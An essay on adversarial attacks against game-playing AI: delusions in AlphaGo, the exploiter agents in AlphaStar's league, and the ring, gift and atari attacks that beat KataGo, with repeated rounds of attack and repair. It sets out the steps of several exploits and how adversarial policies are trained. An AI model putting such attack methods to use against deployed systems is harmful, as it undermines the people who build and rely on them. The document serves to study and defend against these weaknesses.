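A program that always beats its previous version isn't necessarily getting harder to exploit. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the program's final version, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock loses to a new version that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, which loses to one that favours rock. After three rounds of training, the program is back where it started, even though each version beat the one before it.

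Like the results of Ann, Bob and Cem, these results are non-transitive, in that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A builder who tested KataGo only against people and its own old versions would see a consistent ranking with the latest version at the top, and would have to include the adversary to see the cycle.

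Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that programs with similar ratings can differ widely in how they do against their most difficult opponents. They compared training methods in a simplified setting with one map and one type of army. A program trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and one that split its games between self-play and a selection of past versions reached 1,540. The researchers also recorded each program's worst win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training. It was 71% for the program with mixed training but only 46% for the one trained by self-play alone, which typically had a past version that beat it more often than not.

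Self-play can also miss weaknesses because the opponent shares the program's misjudgments. If the network rates a doomed group of stones as safe, the opponent has no reason to attack it, and the game can end without revealing the error.

### What DeepMind knew before Seoul

Just before the match with Lee, each member of the AlphaGo team held out a hand to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver recalls that the guesses varied widely and that his own, 4–1, was "based purely on data". He relied on AlphaGo's known rate of delusions, about one game in five. AlphaGo seemed to play far better than any human except in games where it had a delusion, when "the opposite was true".

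If AlphaGo has a delusion in one of every five games, loses each of those games and wins the rest, Lee has about a 6% chance of winning at least three of the five games. But DeepMind could only measure the delusion rate against the opponents it had. If Lee could steer games so that delusions came up twice as often, his chance of winning the match would rise to about 32%. The rate measured in internal testing could therefore mean a safe match or a risky one, depending on how well Lee could provoke delusions.

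After losing all five games of his match with AlphaGo, Fan Hui returned to DeepMind as an adviser. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* (transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*), he says he played the program morning and afternoon to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and found a "big weakness". A member of the team then explains that AlphaGo evaluated most positions extremely well but a few kinds very poorly, and in those it could mistake a dead group for a living one, or the reverse. The team found it "really hard" to characterise when this would happen.

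Fan held a much lower professional rank than Lee and had never won a formal game against AlphaGo, yet he found a serious weakness once he could play all day without worrying about the score. This suggests that a tester doesn't have to be nearly as good as the program, and that unlimited practice can make up for a large difference in skill.

Fan kept playing AlphaGo almost every day in the following months, according to Quartz. He noticed that once it estimated its chance of winning at above about 70%, it played safe instead of trying to increase its lead. In the first game in Seoul, he recognised this in AlphaGo's 80th move and wrote "Statement of victory!" in his notebook. The program's estimate was 74%. It was useful that he could infer AlphaGo's calculations from its play, but an opponent can't exploit its willingness to give up a few points to protect a lead.

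The team's other tests were also worrying. In the film, a team member says that AlphaGo had won one game and lost one in the previous week's evaluation match, and that the loss would have looked "extremely foolish" in public. The researchers were preparing version 18 and planned to use it only if it was clearly better. Some of the tests went wrong, and repeating them put the team about a day behind. They froze the code, knowing that delusions could still happen, and flew to Seoul with version 18.

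DeepMind knew how often the flaw occurred, but that is different from knowing what causes it or how to bring it about. People who have studied flaws in Go programs have often known one of these things without the others:

| Who | How often the flaw occurs | What causes it | How to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, before Seoul | About one game in five | Gaps in AlphaGo's knowledge, of no clear type | No reliable method |
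| Lee Sedol, after game 4 | Unknown | Unexpected moves, in his view | One sequence in one position |
| David Wu, before the adversary | Rarely in ordinary games | A misjudgment of rings | By setting up a position, but not from a normal start |
| Kellin Pelrine, after studying the adversary | Whenever he could build the ring | The same misjudgment | From a normal start, with 14 wins in 15 games |

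A builder deciding whether to play a match may only need to know how often the flaw occurs, and Silver's prediction was exactly right. An opponent needs to know how to trigger it. Knowing the cause helps builders fix the flaw, but Silver came to think they could fix it without that knowledge.

### Silver's case for more self-play

Silver argues that the only way to remove errors from a complex system is to let it correct them itself. When AlphaGo predicts a win and then loses, it has misjudged something, and training adjusts its estimates. With enough games, this should repair a delusion even if no person understands it.

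Silver cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat the previous version 100–0. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says the team had collected 100 positions that caused delusions. AlphaZero judged all of them correctly without being trained on them specifically. When the team restarted training with new random weights, the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order.

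Silver also made a testable prediction. If someone later ran AlphaZero's method with more computing power, he said, the new system would beat the old one 100–0. A couple of years later, a still larger system would beat that one 100–0, and this would continue for at least the rest of his life.

The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, asked whether correcting some errors might introduce others. Silver agreed that it does, but said each step is still progress towards perfect play in a two-player game, provided the program has enough capacity, as it would with a table that has a separate entry for every position.

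This works with a table because the program can correct positions backwards from the end of the game. Once it has the results of the final moves, it can work out the best move one turn earlier, then two turns earlier, and correcting one entry never makes another less accurate. But the program also has to visit every position that matters. Go has far too many positions for that, so a real program has to use a network, in which many positions share the same weights. Training on one position changes how the network evaluates others, and positions that rarely come up get little correction.

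Silver's prediction could therefore come true for decades while every version remained easy to exploit. Write $\pi_k$ for version $k$, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Silver predicts that

$$v(\pi_{k+1}, \pi_k) \approx 1 \quad \text{for every } k$$

To be safe from every opponent, a version would also need a high value of

$$\min_{\sigma} v(\pi_k, \sigma)$$

The first formula concerns one opponent, the previous version, while the second concerns the worst-case opponent. Suppose every version misjudges rings but none ever tries to capture one. Each new version could beat the last 100–0 through better play elsewhere on the board, yet someone who attacked rings could beat them all.

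A 100–0 score is strong evidence of how a program does against that opponent, because a program with even a 3% chance of losing each game would win 100 in a row less than 5% of the time. But the score is poor evidence of how the program would do against anyone else. Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero, and the version that beat the other was easier to exploit.

The 100 positions have a similar limit, because they came from delusions that DeepMind already knew about. AlphaZero's perfect score is the best support for Silver's argument, because it shows that training can repair a flaw without anyone explaining it. But the score doesn't show whether AlphaZero had kinds of flaws that the positions didn't cover. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which learned by similar self-play, all misjudged rings.

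AlphaZero fixed its delusions in a regular order, which may help to explain this. If self-play always corrects certain errors late, separate training runs will tend to share the errors that remain when training stops. Builders who train a second copy and play it against the first may therefore learn less than they expect.

### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. They see only the map near their own units, so they have to scout. DeepMind's StarCraft team already doubted that self-play was enough. Vinyals said that ordinary self-play got stuck on a subset of the possible strategies, so his team trained a league of programs with different goals to expose AlphaStar to more of the strategies that people use.

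DeepMind announced the first results in January 2019 in another post, *AlphaStar* (2019), where it wrote that the league found the approaches that were "least likely to go wrong". After beating TLO, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, 5–0 on 19 December. DeepMind drew a different program from the league for each game, so MaNa couldn't use what he learned about a program against it in the next game.

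Those programs could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. After seven days of training, it was rated over 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost as high as a version without the camera. Packt's *Google DeepMind's AI AlphaStar beats StarCraft II pros TLO and MaNa* reports that the team had no chance to test it against a professional before a live exhibition game in January, which MaNa won.

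According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), MaNa scouted carefully and built an overpowering army of Immortals. He chose them to counter AlphaStar's large numbers of Stalkers, a lighter unit that Immortals are good at destroying. DeepMind's October announcement uses these two units and a third, the Void Ray, to show how StarCraft resembles rock-paper-scissors.

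MaNa's one win is weak evidence of a systematic failure. Even a program that beats him 90% of the time will sometimes lose, and he never had a rematch to try the plan again. He also faced a new prototype with a more restricted view, so he may not have learned to beat the programs that beat him in December. Still, his win shows that a high rating within the league didn't guarantee a win against a professional.

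When Vinyals looked closely at AlphaStar's games, he saw that it sometimes failed to scout and would have been in trouble if its opponent had used invisible units. He didn't claim that it was unbeatable. The builders noticed this even in games that AlphaStar won, which suggests that a professional can help reveal a flaw without exploiting it.

### The league's built-in attackers

By October, DeepMind had a more systematic league, with 12 programs in training at once. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, and the league had programs for all of them:

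- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The rest went to opponents they had forgotten how to beat and to past attackers.
- Three main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents. When one of them was losing too often to learn anything, it practised against older versions of the main agents.
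- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no past member of the league could beat.

Over 44 days, the 12 programs regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 members. A main exploiter added its copy once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games or reached a time limit. It then restarted from a network trained to imitate human players and trained to find another attack.

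These restarts would be of little use if an exploiter needed months to become competitive. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study that rebuilt this kind of league, infers from AlphaStar's results that AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within one training period. The TStarBot-X team had fewer computers, so the same amount of training would have taken them more than ten days per period.

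A main agent also has to meet an attack often enough to learn from it. If it loses to one opponent out of 900, its average win rate falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The league therefore chose past members in proportion to how hard they were to beat. If $p_B$ is the agent's chance of beating member $B$, the chance of drawing $B$ is

$$\frac{(1 - p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1 - p_C)^k}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and $k$ sets how strongly the league favours difficult opponents. With $k = 2$ and three candidates that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

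Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters helped. They used the simplified setting again and compared whole leagues by letting each choose its best mixture of players against the other:

| Members of the league | Main agents' rating | League's score against other leagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

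This is good evidence that attackers make a league harder to exploit. But each league faced only members of the other leagues, so the scores don't measure how it would do against a strategy that none of the leagues had discovered.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on, while the main agents did better against 17 opponents kept out of the league and trained to follow particular human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs of growing robustness. The second is more convincing, because exploiters can also fail from too little training, as the KataGo adversary did against search early on.

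Including exploiters also revealed many more cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, the researchers found about 3 million cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. A builder who had only the main agents' results might have concluded that StarCraft has almost no cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) also found that cycles began to appear in the league's results as exploiters joined, but warns that this pattern reflects how DeepMind trained AlphaStar and may not be true of StarCraft in general. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) examined results between 888 league members and found the cycles mostly in the middle of training, with late versions usually dominating.

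DeepMind then entered AlphaStar in StarCraft's online ranking system under anonymous names. The final version won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They had cut short the test of a version from midway through training because it lost its anonymity after 50 games. Keeping AlphaStar anonymous was sensible for measuring strength, since opponents who recognised it might have played differently. To find out whether people could exploit it, the researchers would have had to tell opponents they were playing AlphaStar and allow rematches.

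In DeepMind's October announcement, MaNa said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He may have been right, but he would have needed a series of games against a frozen copy to prove it.

### What outsiders added

DeepMind had lacked a complete sequence of moves that led its program into a delusion until Lee played one in Seoul, ending with move 78. Even then, Maddison said it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the defeat.

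Pajkatt beat OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot with an early magic wand, a purchase its builders hadn't allowed in training. More self-play under the same restriction wouldn't have revealed this weakness, but Pajkatt had no reason to follow that restriction.

The AlphaStar team had rated one version of its program only against other programs until MaNa became the first professional to play it. Like Pajkatt, MaNa had learned the game independently of the program's training data and its builders' choices, so he was less likely to share its blind spots. A program trained as an adversary can also be partly independent, especially if it starts from random weights, as the one that beat KataGo did.

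Builders can bring some of this independence into their own testing by working with outside players. Fan Hui worked with DeepMind before the match with Lee, and TLO advised the AlphaStar team and co-authored its paper. Testing also needs to start early, because weaknesses can take time to fix. Fan said that everyone on the AlphaGo team worked harder to fix the weakness he had found, but that it was difficult to fix quickly, and the match began before they had finished.

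## Whether a known weakness can be repaired

DeepMind ran out of time to fix the weakness that Fan Hui had found in AlphaGo. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has had since late 2022 to deal with the cyclic attack, in which KataGo misjudges a group of stones that forms a ring. If builders can permanently fix a flaw once they are shown it, one round of testing with an outside player might be enough.

Some flaws are easy to fix. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code to stop their first attack, which made KataGo pass too early. But KataGo misjudges rings because of its network's weights, so nobody can correct this by rewriting a rule. Wu has to retrain the network and hope that it learns the general idea and not just the examples.

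In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They played the old attack against each defended program, then trained new adversaries against that program. They wanted a program that wouldn't lose through mistakes an ordinary player would avoid, and that would take a lot of computation to attack. They measured this computation as a percentage of that used to train the program. Training a copy of the program would take 100%, and the copy would win half its games against the original, so an attacker should never need more than 100% to win half the time.

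### Training on attacked positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from handmade positions based on the cyclic attack, to give it more practice with rings. He added more positions as Go players online found other kinds of ring, until these games made up a few tenths of a per cent of the total.

This stopped the old attack. The original adversary won no games against the strongest December 2023 network. A builder who checked the repair by replaying the attack would have concluded that the repair had worked.

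However, further training produced adversaries that could beat the repaired networks. Wang and colleagues had already done this with a network from May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues did it with two later ones. The table gives training in GPU-days, meaning a day's work for one V100 graphics processor:

| KataGo network | New adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Additional training for this adversary | Adversary's total training, as a share of KataGo's |
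|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 97% | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 GPU-days | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 GPU-days | 9% |

(Wang and colleagues put the first adversary's share at almost 14% because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training.)

All four adversaries used rings. The one trained against the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that the repair had left fewer openings. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%. The next adversary built a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

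The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, since no later adversary matched the first one's 97% win rate. But new attacks didn't require steadily more training. Of the three adversaries used against repaired networks, the last needed the least additional training and did best. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the one before it took longer because its curriculum was slow and it happened to settle on a ring that was hard to improve. If so, its longer training reflected bad luck in the search more than the strength of the defence.

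### The gift attack

The team also found an attack on the December 2023 network that didn't use rings. To find it, they trained a copy of the original adversary saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. After 6% as much training as KataGo, this new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting they estimate is superhuman.

The attack uses a rule against repetition. A group of stones is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The adversary leaves a group with only one eye inside KataGo's territory, where KataGo should eventually capture it. The "gift" then goes as follows:

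1. KataGo adds a stone next to one it already has there, for no benefit, and leaves both open to capture.
2. The adversary captures the two stones.
3. KataGo would like to take back the capturing stone. But that would restore the position from before the gift, which the superko rule forbids.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary makes a second eye. The group that should have died is now safe.

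*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, shows this in one game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 98% by move 24. At move 206 it harmlessly offered two stones, and it kept making such offers. By move 263 the adversary had formed an eye at the top of the board, so another offer there would be disastrous. KataGo made one at move 344, and the adversary completed its second eye at move 347. The same thing happened on the left at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

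A person could avoid this by not offering the stones. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, but Wu found that its output in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different superko rule. He thinks the network may have learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters, and because similar shapes come up in ordinary games where offering the stones is harmless.

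Kellin Pelrine, who had earlier learned the cyclic attack, reproduced the gift attack by hand in March 2024. Playing White, he took the left and bottom of the board and prepared three places where KataGo might offer stones. He turned down the first offer, at move 177, because KataGo could then have threatened to capture four of his stones. KataGo made a second offer at move 193 and a third at move 215. The third revived Pelrine's largest dead group, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards.

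KataGo used only one visit per move in that game, well below the 64 at which the team considers it superhuman. Pelrine failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't give away the stones. The team suspects that the rest of the board also has to be balanced so that no other move looks much more valuable, which is hard for a person to judge. The gift attack is therefore good evidence of a second flaw but much weaker evidence that people can exploit it.

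Pelrine did better with rings. Using the attack with the fixed inside shape, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He won by making his last threat look like an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. Before the repairs, he had won almost every game against a program based on KataGo. The repairs had therefore probably made the attack harder for people, though a strong amateur could still learn it.

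### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's handmade positions covered only attacks people had already seen. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new ones by training the defender and the attacker in turn. They started with the undefended 2022 network and trained it on a mixture of 18% games against the original adversary and 82% self-play. When its results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. They did this nine times, then trained one more set of attacks against the final version.

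Defending against a known attack took little compute. In the first round, KataGo stopped improving against the original adversary after 14 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that adversary. All nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the attacks took 5,114. With enough search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained against.

New attacks still beat it:

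| Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's total training, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari", from an early copy of the original | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| "Atari" | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| "Stall", from the finished original | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| "Stall" | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

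The atari adversary had no access to the eight intermediate versions of KataGo, so it resembles an outsider who sees only the finished product. It gets KataGo to build a ring containing bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can play at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which uses up the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones that were one move from capture.

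The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both using 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final defended one, a rating difference of about 115 points. A developer who wants the strongest program for normal games might reject such a repair. Wu used a much smaller share of attacked positions in training.

A builder could also have stopped too soon by mistaking a weak adversary for a successful repair. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary did badly whenever KataGo used at least 16 visits, but the ninth adversary beat those versions of KataGo even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack, so their failure was weak evidence that KataGo was robust.

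### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence changed the network's structure. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this is why KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring. If that were the only cause, a network that could compare distant points directly might avoid the mistake.

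Tseng and colleagues built a Go AI using a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. It divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it matches the best humans when it uses 32,768 search visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

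The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. As with ELF OpenGo, that is too many for such a weak player to win by luck. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, still using rings. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% as much compute as the transformer's own training. Including the original adversary's training, the total was 467%, a figure that is high partly because the transformer had so little training itself.

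The new adversary also did well against a small convolutional network that the team had trained for comparison, so it wasn't relying on some peculiarity of transformers. The weakness also doesn't seem to be temporary, because both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as they got stronger.

### Why the network keeps misjudging rings

The transformer result rules out the simplest version of the convolution theory, that replacing the convolutions would remove the flaw. Wu could still be right about how KataGo's network counts liberties. A transformer could learn a different shortcut that also fails on rings, or even the same one, since being able to compare distant points doesn't guarantee that a network will count correctly. The team also leaves open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

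A later experiment suggests that a network's architecture still matters. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70% of its games, and the mixed network in 24%.

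But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's December 2023 network did even better against the original adversary, losing no games, but it still lost most of its games to a new one. The 24% is therefore good evidence that the mixed network handles some rings better, but not that it would resist a determined attacker.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only itself can settle on a way of judging groups that works only for ordinary ones. But the networks that Ju's team tested had learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still very vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than where the games come from.

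Wu gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players have a rule of thumb for spotting a false eye, one that won't keep a group alive. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. This often confuses people at first, but most understand it after a few examples. A network trained mostly on ordinary groups applies what works for them to looped groups too, and seems to need examples of each variation before it stops.

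There are far too many variations to supply by hand. Rings differ in size, eyes, liberties, kos and the number of other groups in the fight. A fight that varied in only eight ways, with three possibilities for each, would have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations.

This explanation fits the experiments better than the others. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, KataGo still lost to rings with a slightly different shape inside. The differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is always to capture the inner group before losing the ring. The explanation also fits the gift attack, which depends on a rare exception to a usually harmless pattern. Wu's theory about counting liberties in a ring can't explain the gift attack.

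### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the same conversation, which Go Magic adapted from the All Things Go podcast, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can always defeat the network.

Training to fix KataGo's blind spots and particular misjudgments was still going on in 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, its page of specialised versions. The page also warns that a very small network may be especially weak at large groups and capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are in such cases".

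In October 2025 KataGo's developers added an experimental feature, off by default, for people who use the program to study games. According to the release notes collected in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), if a user follows a line of play until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can retain that finding when the user goes back to an earlier position. This should help someone who already suspects a mistake, but during a match nobody would be there to guide KataGo to the right move.

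The biggest change came in mid-2026, when KataGo released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis website AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis with the same amount of search and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That is encouraging because ring attacks are complicated fights, but the announcement doesn't mention rings, and an improvement in normal games wouldn't show that the flaw had gone. The team's own transformer was also vulnerable, though it was much weaker than KataGo.

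The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They left out a larger and stronger network that was available at the time because their software would have needed more work to run it. Their results don't measure how easily someone could beat KataGo today. To test that, someone would have to freeze one of the 2026 networks, train a new adversary against it, and replay the old attacks.

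### Whether repairs will eventually be enough

Some evidence supports the hopeful view that each repair makes the next attack rarer and harder to carry out. The project website for *Adversarial policies in Go* describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". The gift, atari and stall attacks mostly stop working when KataGo searches more. Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to win with one of the newer ring attacks.

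On the pessimistic reading, each repair closes one opening and leaves others nearby. Suppose that a repair fixes the flaw that someone has shown the builders, along with a fraction $g$ of all the similar flaws that remain. After $k$ repairs, the share of those flaws still open is about

$$(1 - g)^k$$

Nine repairs leave 4% of them if $g$ is 30%, and 91% if $g$ is 1%. Nobody has measured $g$ for KataGo, but the nine-round experiment suggests $g$ is low, since two of the adversaries trained against the final version found rings that beat it without having followed the earlier rounds.

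So far, the evidence favours the pessimistic reading for ring attacks. Each of the defended programs that Tseng and colleagues attacked lost most of its games at a strong setting to at least one new adversary, and attacking KataGo's own networks took no more resources in May 2024 than it had before. Attacks did become less reliable, as the hopeful reading holds, and the newer networks may be more resistant. But for the networks that researchers have tested, one round with an outside player would not have been enough to repair the weakness.

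Defence can also be harder than the difference in resources suggests. In the nine-round experiment, attacks took 18 times the resources of defences, but a builder who wants to repair flaws before anyone exploits them has to find the attacks first, and so must do both. Waiting for outsiders to report flaws takes much less work, but the program stays vulnerable in the meantime.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, or finding training methods that let the program learn more from each attack. They also suggest updating a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, much as Libratus's builders did overnight. That could work for a program kept on its owner's private server. But anyone can keep a frozen copy of KataGo to practise against, although an attack that works on the copy may fail against a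 newer version.

Outside players can also help after the first repair. Go players online had not discovered the cyclic attack, but once it was public they found kinds of ring that Wu's original positions didn't cover, and he added them to the training.
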